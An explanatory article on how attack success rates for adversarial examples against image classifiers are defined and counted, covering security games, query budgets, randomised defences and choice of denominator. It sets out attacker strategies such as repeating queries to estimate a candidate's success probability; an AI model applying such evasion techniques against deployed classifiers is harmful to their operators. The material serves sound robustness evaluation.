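# Measuring how often adversarial examples succeed when the attacker's queries are limited

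## Adversarial examples, oracles and security games

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. The best-known examples are images. A change too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, choose the wrong label. The problem is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples against neural networks by numerical optimisation.

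The methods of 2013 required full access to the model, which many attackers lack. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers typically lets customers send in images and read the answers, and it may charge for each answer or cap their number. An attacker with the same access has to work from those answers alone. How often the attacker succeeds depends on the quality of the attack and on what the tester counts as an answer and as a success. These definitions matter most when the classifier uses random numbers, because the same image can then succeed once and fail the next time.

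### The three conditions

Consider a small classifier C for handwritten digits. Its inputs are greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, the format of the widely used MNIST dataset, so each image is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The strokes are white on black. C first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, with the cut-off at 0.5, and then outputs one of ten labels. The attacker begins with a starting image x, which shows a 4, and puts forward an altered version x′, the *candidate*. In the definition that Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, use, x′ is an adversarial example if

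- it is close to the starting image: d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is a distance and ε the perturbation limit;
- its true label is still that of the starting image: f(x′) = y, where f stands for the correct answer and y here is 4;
- the classifier gets it wrong: C(x′) ≠ y.

Suppose the 4 has an open top, and a single dark pixel of value 0.25 separates its two upper strokes. The attacker lightens this pixel to 0.55. C now rounds it up to white, which closes the gap, and outputs 9. A person still sees a 4 with a slight smudge.

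No program can check the second condition, since a program that always knew the true label would make the classifier unnecessary. In practice, evaluations use the distance limit as a proxy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explicitly states the assumption that small changes do not alter the true class. The assumption fails if ε is large enough, because the attacker can then draw an actual 9. In some fields, distance is the wrong measure. For example, the author of a malicious program may change it as much as they like, provided that it still does its damage.

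The third condition also doesn't specify what happens when C already mislabels the starting image x. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often require C to label x correctly, but that some count x′ as adversarial whenever C labels it differently from x. If a tester imposes neither requirement, the attacker can succeed on such an image by returning it unchanged.

An attack is *untargeted* if any wrong label will do, and *targeted* if the attacker needs a particular wrong label t, which makes the condition C(x′) = t. Turning the 4 into a 9 succeeds as an untargeted attack, but as a targeted attack only if t was 9. Targeted attacks are therefore at least as hard as untargeted ones, and their difficulty depends on the target. Sharad and colleagues test two targets for each image, the next class in numerical order and the class with the lowest predicted probability.

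Three distances are in common use. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. They can rank the same two alterations in opposite orders:

| Alteration of the 4 | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel lightened by 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| All 784 pixels moved by 0.1, up or down | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

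An L∞ limit of 0.2 permits the second alteration and forbids the first, while an L2 limit of 1 does the reverse, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the distance measure and limit used. Typical values of ε also vary with the dataset. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, describes a standard attack whose L∞ limit is 0.3 for MNIST digits but about 0.03 (8 on a scale of 0 to 255) for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10.

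### What the attacker knows

NIST distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A *black-box* attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, but may be able to send it inputs and read the predictions. A *grey-box* attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture, for instance, but not the parameters (the numbers the network learned in training).

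*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of black-box access: *score-based*, in which each answer contains a probability for every label, and *decision-based*, in which the attacker sees only the predicted label. For the digit classifier, a score-based attacker might see the probability of 9 rise from 2% to 5% and know that the last change helped, while a decision-based attacker would see "4" both times.

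Sharad and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who may know the neural network completely but is unaware of the defence that its operator has added. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker, except as a bare minimum, and they have a good argument. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security, the defender must assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. The defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying. Random numbers that the classifier draws afresh for each answer meet both conditions, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector that the operator adds to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

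### Oracles and security games

In cryptography, an *oracle* is a system that answers a certain kind of question without showing how it reaches the answers. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), an introduction to electronic voting, gives the example of an oracle that encrypts any message the attacker chooses, under a key the attacker never sees. The digit classifier on the company's server is an oracle in the same sense, with an image as the question and a label as the answer.

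Fenaux and Kerschbaum describe everything an attacker knows in terms of oracles. One oracle returns labels, another returns scores, and a third returns the model's parameters. They rank one oracle above another if an efficient program can compute the second oracle's answers from the first's. Scores rank above labels because the label is the entry with the highest score, whereas nobody can reconstruct the scores from the label. Parameters rank above both. The label and score oracles also keep a count of the queries that remain. The parameter oracle needs no such count because an attacker who holds the parameters can run a private copy of the model as often as desired. If the classifier is randomised, however, even a perfect copy does not reveal which random numbers the real one will draw next.

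Cryptographers place oracles inside *security games*. A game has a *challenger*, who runs the system honestly, and an *adversary*, who tries to do what a secure system should prevent. The rules fix what the adversary sees, which oracles it may use, and the winning condition. Keeler and Smyth stress that a game is a probability experiment that defines security, and that nobody has to carry it out. Their first example concerns encryption with a public key, which anyone may use to encrypt, and a private key, which alone decrypts:

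1. The adversary chooses two messages.
2. The challenger generates the two keys, picks one of the messages by a fair coin flip, encrypts it with the public key and hands over the result.
3. The adversary guesses which message it was, and wins if the guess is right.

An adversary that guesses blindly wins half the time, so no definition can demand that it never win. The definition demands instead that, for every efficient adversary,

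Pr[adversary wins] ≤ 1/2 + negl(κ).

Here κ is a security parameter, such as the length of the key, and negl(κ) is a *negligible* quantity, meaning that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in κ, as 2^(−κ) does. If a scheme always encrypted the same message in the same way, the adversary could encrypt the first message with the public key, compare the result with the ciphertext it was given, and win every time. Such a scheme does not meet the definition, which is one reason modern encryption uses random numbers. In games where a blind guess has practically no chance, such as forging a signature, the bound is negl(κ) alone.

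The adversary's *advantage* is how much better it does than a trivial strategy, which requires no skill or information. In the encryption game, the advantage is the probability of winning minus 1/2, so an adversary that wins half its games has an advantage of zero.

The trivial strategy against a classifier is to submit the starting image unaltered, which succeeds if the classifier mislabels it. Fenaux and Kerschbaum use this baseline in their own game for adversarial examples. In the figures they collect, an attack named LGV succeeded on 45.4% of images against Inception-v3, a classifier for photographs, but Inception-v3 also mislabels about 23.8% of unaltered images. The attack therefore gains about 22 percentage points over the baseline, though this figure is rough because the baseline rate comes from a different paper. Fenaux and Kerschbaum prefer to subtract the square of the baseline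 rate from the square of the attack's success rate, which gives 0.149 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The analogy with cryptography has limits. A classifier has no key that its operator could lengthen until an attacker's chance of success becomes negligible, and NIST notes that widely used learning algorithms lack the information-theoretic security proofs that some cryptography has. A tester who runs a security game on a classifier usually measures the success rate of one attack. That rate is not a bound on every attacker, and a better attack may succeed more often.

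### Classifiers that use random numbers

A *deterministic* classifier always gives the same image the same label. A *randomised* classifier answers using random numbers that an attacker cannot predict, which is meant to make it harder to prepare an alteration that works. According to Javeri and colleagues, most defences against query-based attacks introduce randomness in some form.

One simple way is to add noise to each pixel. Sharad and colleagues built a defence along these lines. Suppose the digit classifier now adds a random number between −0.1 and +0.1, with every value equally likely, to each pixel before rounding it to black or white. Suppose also that the other pixels are too far from 0.5 for the noise to matter. The pixel that the attacker lightened to 0.55 can now land anywhere between 0.45 and 0.65. In three runs out of four it lies above the cut-off and the label is 9. In the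 fourth it falls below, the gap stays open, and the label is 4. The starting image always keeps its correct label, since its pixel of 0.25 can rise only to 0.35.

In random cropping, the program cuts a window of 26 × 26 pixels out of the image at a random position and enlarges it to the original size. The window can begin in the first, second or third row, and it includes the top row of the image only if it begins there. If the attacker's alteration consists of marks in the top row, and works whenever they survive, it succeeds in one run out of three. Sharad and colleagues test a cropping defence designed by Guo and co-authors, which averages the predictions over 30 random crops. Averaging makes the answer steadier, but the answer still depends partly on chance.

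For such classifiers, whether a candidate meets the third condition, C(x′) ≠ y, can depend on the classifier's random numbers. Sharad and colleagues conclude that it no longer makes sense to speak of a set of adversarial examples. Instead, each candidate has a *success probability* s, the probability over those random numbers that it receives a label the attacker wants. This is 0.75 with the noise above and one third with the cropping. Researchers differ on how to turn s into a count of successes.

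Randomness also has a drawback for the defender. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which describes a method of altering the scores that a classifier returns, advises against the randomised variant of its method because an attacker who knows the defence can repeat one input until two different outputs appear. With the noisy digit classifier and the candidate above, this takes between four and five tries on average.

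### Queries and submissions

An attacker may run the classifier on an input either as a *query*, to learn from the answer, or as a *submission*, to have a candidate scored. In software the two may be the same call, and the difference hardly matters with a deterministic classifier, because if a query on x′ returned 9, a submission of x′ will also return 9.

With a randomised classifier, two testers can score the same attack differently without either making an arithmetical mistake. If a candidate has s = 0.1, an attacker who keeps querying it will see the label 9 after ten tries on average. A tester who ends the test at that moment records a success. A tester who asks the attacker to submit the candidate, and scores it on a *fresh draw*, a new run with new random numbers, will record a failure nine times out of ten.

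Each of the two purposes has its own limit. The *query budget* Q caps the number of answers the attacker may learn from, usually for each starting image. The *submission limit* N caps the number of candidates the attacker may submit for scoring. Published work does not use these terms consistently. Javeri and colleagues give the attacker a budget Q for learning. The counter on Fenaux and Kerschbaum's oracles also limits the information the attacker gets, and scoring is a separate step at the end of their game. Sharad and colleagues' game, EV-CSA (evasion under chosen-sample attacks), has one oracle for learning and another for scoring. Their "query limit" applies to the scoring oracle, so it is N, and the rules do not cap the learning oracle. A "query limit of 100" can therefore describe an attacker who sees 100 answers in all, or one who sees as many answers as it likes and then has 100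 candidates scored.

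## A security game in which the attacker submits candidates

An adversarial example that fools a deterministic classifier will work every time until the operator retrains the model. In *Mix'n'Squeeze*, an earlier version of their study of randomised defences, Sharad, Marson and colleagues (2018) built the EV-CSA game around this weakness. They wanted defences to make adversarial examples rare and also to stop an attacker who already has a candidate from predicting whether it will succeed. No deterministic defence can achieve the second aim, so their game has to define success for classifiers that use random numbers.

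The game scores candidates, some of which fail to fool the classifier. This fits how Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", uses it in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He prefers to apply it to any input that an attacker intends the classifier to get wrong, whether or not the attacker succeeds. If the definition required success, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%.

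### The rules

The targeted version of EV-CSA has thirteen lines. Below, C is the classifier, X a set of natural images, x a starting image, x′ a candidate and t the label the attacker wants.

| Line | Part | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main game | Set two counters to zero: q for submissions, n for successes |
| 2 | Main game | Start an empty list of submitted pairs |
| 3 | Main game | Run the attacker on ε, N, the code of C and X, with access to both oracles |
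| 4 | Main game | Output n/N |
| 5 | Classify(x) | Run C on x |
| 6 | Classify(x) | Give the label to the attacker |
| 7 | Attack(x, x′, t) | If q ≥ N, go to line 4, which ends the game |
| 8 | Attack(x, x′, t) | Require that no pair on the list starts from x |
| 9 | Attack(x, x′, t) | Add 1 to q |
| 10 | Attack(x, x′, t) | Put (x, x′) on the list |
| 11 | Attack(x, x′, t) | Run C on x′, and check that the label is t and that d(x′, x) ≤ ε |
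| 12 | Attack(x, x′, t) | If both conditions hold, add 1 to n |
| 13 | Attack(x, x′, t) | Return, without a message to the attacker |

The tester fixes the perturbation limit ε and the submission limit N. The same thirteen lines cover three kinds of attacker, which differ in how much of C's code they receive. A white-box attacker receives all of it, a black-box attacker receives only what is public, and a grey-box attacker, in Sharad and colleagues' sense, receives the network without the defence.

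X is typically a standard test set such as MNIST, whose images already have labels. The attacker sees all of X at the start, and N can be any number from 1 to the size of X. If N is smaller than the size of X, the attacker will choose the easy images to attack. Suppose X has 1,000 images, C is deterministic, and the attacker has found working adversarial examples for 400 of them. The attacker scores 100% if N = 400, by submitting exactly those examples, but only 40% if N = 1,000. A success rate from this game therefore means little unless the tester also reports N and the size of X.

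### Learning through Classify

An attacker may call the Classify oracle on any input, as often as desired. A white-box attacker gains nothing from these calls because they can run a private copy of C. Sharad and colleagues include the oracle for weaker attackers, such as one who trains a substitute model and prepares adversarial examples against it, hoping they also fool C, or one who does not know that C has a defence.

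Both attackers can use Classify as a filter. Suppose a grey-box attacker prepares 100 candidates, each from a different image, and queries Classify once on each. Forty get the label the attacker wants. If C is deterministic and N = 40, the attacker submits those forty and scores 100% without understanding the defence.

Now suppose that C is randomised and that each of the 100 candidates succeeds with probability s = 0.4. About forty will again pass the filter, but each of these has only a 40% chance of succeeding on the fresh draw that decides its submission, so the attacker should expect 16 successes out of 40. The queries have not raised the success rate, which is the unpredictability that Sharad and colleagues wanted.

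The filter becomes useful again when candidates differ in s. An attacker can query each candidate a thousand times, estimate its s from the answers, and submit only the candidates with the highest estimates. The rules allow this because Classify does not count queries. Randomness therefore protects the classifier against an attacker with unlimited queries only if candidates with s close to 1 are hard to find.

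### Scoring through Attack

Sharad and colleagues stress that the Attack oracle is a device for scoring attackers, not a capability that real attackers have. If C is deterministic, the oracle is unnecessary, because the attacker could hand over a set of N candidates and the tester could get the same score by counting how many of them C gets wrong. If C is randomised, the number of errors on such a set can vary between runs, so the game has to specify which run counts. EV-CSA counts a single run of C on each candidate, which takes place when the attacker submits it.

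For an attacker who makes all N submissions, the expected value of n/N is therefore the average of s over the submitted candidates, counting those beyond ε as zero. This average is the single-draw success rate, and the result of any one game varies around it. Sharad and colleagues consider only attackers who make no random choices, so in their analysis all of this variation comes from the classifier.

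Attack does not return the outcome to the attacker. This matters little while Classify is unlimited, because the attacker can query it on the same candidate and get an equally good draw. Withholding the outcome becomes important when queries are scarce, because each reported outcome would give the attacker an additional answer.

The attacker may submit only one candidate for each starting image. Without this rule, an attacker who had found a single adversarial example could change a few irrelevant pixels, submit the result as a new candidate, and repeat this until all N submissions were used. Almost all of these variants would succeed, and the attacker would score close to 100% after solving one image. Sharad and colleagues argue that such an attacker deserves credit for only one success. Because of the rule, N cannot exceed the size of X. If the classifier is randomised, the rule also prevents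 the attacker from resubmitting a candidate that failed by bad luck.

The denominator is N even if the attacker stops early. An attacker who succeeds with the first submission and then stops scores 1/N, so stopping after an early success doesn't raise the score.

A tester implementing the game has to add two checks that Sharad and colleagues leave to the surrounding definitions. The first is that x belongs to X. Otherwise the attacker could invent a starting image that C already labels as t and submit it unaltered. The second is that t differs from the true label of x, since an unaltered image of a 4 submitted with the target 4 would otherwise count as a success.

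The distance check in line 11 is the easiest part to replace. Fenaux and Kerschbaum use a more general test in their framework, a *distinguisher*, a function D that should output 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for benign ones. It represents whatever detection the attacked system has, such as a human reviewer. Adversarial inputs are perfectly indistinguishable if D outputs 1 equally often for both kinds. Fenaux and Kerschbaum consider this too strict in practice and accept a small difference, which must shrink as the number of inputs grows. They treat the usual distance measures as approximations of such a distinguisher. A distinguisher would suit the malicious programs mentioned earlier, but somebody would first have to supply D, whereas a tester can compute d(x′, x) ≤ ε immediately.

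### A game with five submissions

Suppose a tester plays the game with N = 5, an L∞ limit of ε = 0.3 and a randomised digit classifier. The attacker calls Attack six times:

| Call | Starting image | Largest pixel change | Target | Label on this run | Result | q | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁, a 4 | 0.30 | 9 | 9 | Success | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | x₂, a 1 | 0.25 | 7 | 1 | Failure | 2 | 1 |
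| 3 | x₁ again | 0.28 | 9 | (no run) | Refused | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | x₃, a 3 | 0.45 | 8 | 8 | Beyond ε | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | x₄, a 5 | 0.20 | 6 | 6 | Success | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | x₅, a 7 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 | Failure | 5 | 2 |

The score is 2/5. On call 3 the attacker tries to use x₁ a second time. Line 8 stops this before either counter changes, so the attempt doesn't count as a submission or a success. The candidate on call 4 fools the classifier but is too far from its starting image, so it uses up a submission without counting as a success. On call 6 the classifier gives the candidate a wrong label, but not the attacker's target label. In an untargeted game this would have been a third success.

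Suppose the four candidates within ε have success probabilities of 0.75, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, in table order. The expected score is then (0.75 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/5 = 0.43. No single game can produce this value, because with five submissions every score is a multiple of 0.2. If the tester repeats the game with the same candidates, the score is 2/5 in about half the runs, 3/5 in about 30% and 1/5 in about 17%.

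Whether 2/5 is a good result for the attacker depends on the application. For some systems a single successful candidate is already a breach, while for others only a large number of errors does harm. Sharad and colleagues therefore let the tester choose a threshold τ and define the attacker's advantage as

Pr[n/N ≥ τ].

With the same attacker, classifier and candidates as above, the advantage is 99% for τ = 0.2, 81% for τ = 0.4 and 32% for τ = 0.6. This definition of "advantage" differs from the one in cryptography, which subtracts what a trivial strategy would achieve. If the attacker and the classifier are both deterministic, the advantage is 0 or 1.

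### The flaw in the untargeted version

For untargeted attacks, Sharad and colleagues drop the target t and replace the condition C(x′) = t with C(x′) ≠ C(x), so a candidate succeeds if C labels it differently from the starting image. This differs from their definition of an adversarial example, which compares C(x′) with the true label. If the classifier is randomised, the two conditions can give different success rates even when the attacker submits the starting image unchanged, because C may label the same image differently each time.

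Suppose C has only two labels and labels every unaltered image correctly 90% of the time. The attacker submits x′ = x. The condition now involves two runs of C on the same image, and if the two draws are independent they disagree with probability

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

An attacker who changes nothing scores 18% on average. If the tester compares C(x′) with the true label instead, the same attacker scores 10%, which is the classifier's natural error rate. With more than two labels, the first score can be slightly above 18%, because two wrong answers may differ. With ten labels and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, it is 18.9%.

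The condition also distorts the scores of good attacks. Let p be the probability that C mislabels the starting image, and s the probability that it mislabels the candidate. With two labels, the two draws differ with probability

s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p = p + (1 − 2p)s.

For p = 0.1 this is 0.1 + 0.8s. A perfect candidate, which fools C every time, scores only 90%, because one time in ten C also mislabels the starting image and the two wrong labels agree. The game therefore overstates the success of weak attacks and understates that of strong ones, with scores running from 18% for an unaltered image to 90% for a perfect candidate instead of from 10% to 100%.

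The size of the error depends on how the classifier's mistakes are distributed over the images. If C is always right on 90% of the images and always wrong on the other 10%, its average accuracy is still 90%, but two runs on the same image always give the same answer. The attacker who changes nothing then scores 0% under the condition as written, but still 10% when scored against the true label. So a tester can't correct the score afterwards from the average accuracy alone.

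The choice of comparison is an old ambiguity in the field. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, identified three definitions of success in the literature:

- *Prediction change* compares the label of x′ with the classifier's label for x.
- *Corrupted instance* compares it with the true label of x.
- *Error region* compares it with the true label of x′.

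They agree in the ordinary case and come apart elsewhere, even for a deterministic classifier:

| Case | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4 labelled 4 becomes a smudged 4 labelled 9 | Success | Success | Success |
| A 4 labelled 9 becomes a smudged 4 labelled 4 | Success | Failure | Failure |
| A 4 labelled 9 stays unaltered | Failure | Success | Success |
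| A 4 labelled 4 becomes a real 9 labelled 9 | Success | Success | Failure |
| A 4 labelled 4 becomes a real 9 labelled 4 | Failure | Failure | Success |

In the second case, the attacker has corrected one of the classifier's mistakes, but this is still a success under the prediction-change definition. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because only it guarantees that the classifier misclassifies x′. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also define untargeted success this way. However, the definition is hard to apply because labels for altered images are usually unavailable, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. Under the usual assumption that alterations within ε leave the true label unchanged, the corrupted-instance definition gives the same result and requires only the labels of the starting images.

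Prediction change agrees with the other two if we also assume that C labels the starting image correctly. For a deterministic classifier, the tester can ensure this by removing the images that C mislabels. This does not work for a randomised classifier, because C may label an image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. The untargeted version of EV-CSA therefore relies on an assumption that fails for randomised classifiers, which the game was designed to cover.

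The game already assumes that the images in X have labels, so line 11 can be fixed simply by comparing C(x′) with the true label of x. The problem probably doesn't affect the published results, because Sharad and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy on adversarial examples and define accuracy by the true label. Two of them, Marson and Karame, later worked on *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023), which studies defences that activate only when the classifier is unsure. That paper compares the classifier's output with a fixed source class, the label predicted for the starting image. The undefended classifier labels all the test images correctly, so the source class is the true label and the problem does not arise.

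### What counts as an effective defence

Sharad and colleagues use the game to define when a defence works. Let C be a classifier and C* the same classifier with the defence added. The defence is *effective* against an attack if

- the attack's success rate is much lower against C* than against C, or
- the attack needs a much larger ε against C* to reach the success rate it had against C.

The second condition covers defences that force an attack to make more visible changes without stopping it. If an attack succeeds on 80% of images at ε = 0.1 without the defence but needs ε = 0.3 to reach 80% with it, the defence may be worth having, even though the success rate at ε = 0.3 is unchanged.

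The definition does not quantify "much", so two testers who both see a fall from 90% to 60% can disagree about whether the defence is effective. The threshold τ could make the definition more precise if a tester required, for example, that the probability of reaching τ be above 95% without the defence and below 5% with it. Sharad and colleagues do not take this step, and leave both τ and N to be chosen for each application.

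The definition is also relative to one attack, whereas the security definition for encryption covers every efficient adversary. A defence can therefore be called effective under this definition only against a named attack. For example, Sharad and colleagues list results for an earlier defence by Xu and co-authors, which rounds MNIST pixels to black or white. Rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100% against one attack designed to keep the L∞ distance small, but left it at 0% against the L0 version of the same attack.

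The definition does not include accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a "defence" makes the digit classifier output 4 for every image. No attack can then meet the untargeted condition as written, because C(x′) always equals C(x). The success rate falls to zero, so the defence counts as perfectly effective even though the classifier is worthless. If the tester instead compares C(x′) with the true label, an attacker who changes nothing succeeds on every image that is not a 4, and the defence scores poorly.

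Real defences involve a milder form of the same trade-off, so Zimmer and colleagues report both the accuracy on unaltered images and the *robust accuracy*, which is 1 minus the attack's success rate. They found that one defence, which adds random noise to the input, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost 13 percentage points at a noise level of 0.07, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost 30 points. A tester using the definition above would consider only the gain in robust accuracy.

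### Adding a query budget

As written, EV-CSA lets the attacker see only labels but request any number of them. Few real systems allow unlimited queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) argued that the typical black-box threat model of the time, in which the attacker sees the full output on any number of inputs, gave attackers more access than many deployed classifiers do. They defined more restrictive settings, in which the attacker has a limited number of queries, sees only part of the output, or sees only the label.

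EV-CSA can express a limited number of queries with one more counter, c, which starts at zero. Classify then works as follows:

1. If c ≥ Q, return nothing.
2. Otherwise, add 1 to c.
3. Run C on x and give the label to the attacker.

When the budget runs out, the attacker gets no more answers but can still submit candidates. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's framework, the attacker can check the number of remaining queries at any time. The equivalent here is to give the attacker Q at the start, along with ε and N. For a score-based attacker, Classify would return the probabilities of all labels instead of the label alone.

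The budget Q limits only an attacker who lacks the code of C. With Q = 0 and no code, the attacker must rely entirely on a substitute model. With an infinite Q, the game is the original EV-CSA.

To see what the budget changes, suppose an attacker has two candidates for the same image, with success probabilities of 0.75 and 0.4, and does not know which is which. The attacker may submit only one to Attack.

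- With Q = 0 the attacker picks one at random and succeeds with probability 0.575, the average of the two.
- With Q = 2 the attacker queries each candidate once. If only one of them gets the wanted label, the attacker submits that one, and otherwise tosses a coin. This picks the better candidate 67.5% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.636.
- With unlimited queries the attacker can identify the better candidate almost with certainty and succeeds with probability 0.75.

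The Attack oracle does not report whether each candidate succeeded. If it did, an attacker with Q = 2 and N = 100 would receive up to 102 answers, and the query budget would barely limit the attacker's feedback.

A budget for each starting image is more common but takes more care to enforce, because Classify receives only the input x, which does not show which starting image the query is for. The cleaner solution is to play a separate game for each image, with N = 1 and a fresh budget, and average the results. If the tester instead played one game, required the attacker to name the starting image with each query, and kept a counter for each image, an attacker who had given up on one image could use that image's budget for queries about another. Separate games also prevent the attacker from using what it learned from one image on the next, though a real attacker could do this.

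With these changes, the game comes close to the protocol of Zimmer and colleagues. Their attacker does not know the classifier's internals and can make at most Q = 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10, with an L2 limit of 3. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the attacker can make 40,000 queries and the L2 limit is 21. They use 100 starting images and divide the number of successful candidates by 100. This corresponds to N = 100 and an X of the same size, so the attacker cannot choose the easy images.

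The remaining difference concerns randomised classifiers. Zimmer and colleagues count a final candidate as successful if the classifier prefers some other label to the source class, but their formula does not specify which run of the classifier decides this. A tester could use the last answer the attacker saw, a fresh draw or an average over many draws, and each choice could give a different success rate. EV-CSA decides success by running C once more after the attacker has committed to a candidate.

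## What a success rate counts when the classifier is deterministic

With a deterministic classifier, each candidate's success probability s is either 0 or 1, so the success rate is the number of successes divided by a total. Two testers who watch the same attack on the same images can report different rates if they divide by different totals.

### The choice of denominator

Suppose an attacker starts from 100 images of handwritten digits and uses a substitute model to prepare candidate adversarial examples. The real classifier already mislabels 20 of the images, so the attacker skips them. For another 20, the attacker finds no candidate that fools the substitute and gives up. The attacker returns a candidate for each of the remaining 60, and 48 of these candidates fool the real classifier.

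| Images in the denominator | Successes | Number of images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 48 + 20 already mislabelled | 100 | 68% |
| Images first classified correctly | 48 | 80 | 60% |
| Images with a returned candidate | 48 | 60 | 80% |

The rate over all images is the share that the classifier gets wrong under attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which covers recognising radio transmitters by their signals, divides the number of wrong labels by the total number of test signals. An operator who wants to know how many errors to expect needs this figure. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found it unclear why errors on slightly altered inputs should be a different kind of security problem from a classifier's other errors. On that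 view, the 20 natural errors belong in the count. However, the rate overstates the attack's success, since an attacker who changes nothing scores 20%.

Many testers therefore count only the images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, so that an attacker who changes nothing has a success rate of zero. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) tested SimBA, the attack in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, on 1,000 such photographs "to avoid artificially inflating the success rate". For the same reason, *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of models that combine sound, images and text, leaves out questions that the model answers wrongly without an attack.

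Dividing by the returned candidates gives the highest figure because it leaves out the 20 images on which the attacker gave up. The main measure in the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) is the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number of adversarial examples. *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (2025) likewise divides by the number of examples generated. Both formulas leave out images for which the attack produces nothing. This is harmless if the attack always returns a candidate, but some attacks query the classifier and stop only when the label changes. If such an attack returns only candidates that changed the label, its success rate over returned candidates is always 100%. In a targeted test by Guo and colleagues, one variant of SimBA had still failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries. Its success rate would be about 97.5% over all the test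 images and 100% over the returned candidates, and the second figure would still be 100% if it had failed on half the images.

The rate over returned candidates is still useful to an attacker who has prepared candidates on a substitute model and wants to know how many will work on the real one.

### Converting one rate into another

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give a formula that connects two of the denominators. Let e be the natural error rate and r the success rate over the images first classified correctly. The share of all images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack is

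(1 − e)(1 − r).

In the example this is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The success rate over all images, a, is the remainder:

a = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − r) = e + (1 − e)r = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68.

A reader who knows e can also go the other way, with r = (a − e)/(1 − e).

The formula works only if every image the classifier mislabels at the start still counts as an error at the end. This may not hold if the tester also alters those images, because some alterations accidentally correct the classifier's mistake. Suppose this happens to 5 of the 20 mislabelled digits. Accuracy then falls from 80% to 37% instead of 32%, and calculating r from the fall gives 43/80, or about 54%, although the attack succeeded on 60%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports this error. For some attacks, only the altered images were available, so the study had to approximate the success rate.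 A check on 36 models, using 19 attacks for which the original images were also available, found that the approximation was too low for this reason.

The theoretical counterpart of the rate over all images is *adversarial risk*, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define as the probability that a random image has an adversarial example within the perturbation limit, whether or not anybody finds it. The success rate of any one attack only estimates a lower bound on this risk, since the 32 digits on which the attack above failed may still have adversarial examples.

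### Comparing classifiers

Counting only the images first classified correctly works well for comparing attacks on one classifier, but less well for comparing classifiers. As *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) points out, two classifiers tested on the same images may get different ones right, so their success rates have different denominators. Suppose classifier A labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack fools it on 45 of them, while classifier B labels 60 correctly and the attack fools it on 24. The success rate is 50% against A and 40% against B, which makes B look more robust even though A still labels 45 images correctly after the attack and B only 36. B's success rate is lower partly because B had already misclassified many of the images, which may well have been the easiest to attack.

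Reporting the natural error rate next to the success rate is simpler than testing only on images that both classifiers label correctly, and it loses nothing. The set of images that every classifier labels correctly shrinks with each classifier added to the comparison, and the remaining images are increasingly easy.

Averaging can also change the result. *SAIPAS* (2025), which studies attacks on classifiers that recognize objects in radar images, computes a rate for each class and averages the rates. If an attack fools a classifier on 20 of 40 correctly labelled 4s and on all 10 correctly labelled 9s, the rate is 60% over the 50 images but 75% as an average of the two classes. *SAIPAS* also lists "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" as names for the same measure, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone what the tester counted.

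Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found similar confusion in research on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse. Definitions of the attack success rate were often ambiguous, and the published code often left out the calculation. They liken some published comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Researchers usually can't repair such a comparison afterwards unless detailed records were kept. For the digit example, four numbers would be enough: 100 images, 80 first classified correctly, 60 returned candidates and 48 successes.

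### The game of Fenaux and Kerschbaum

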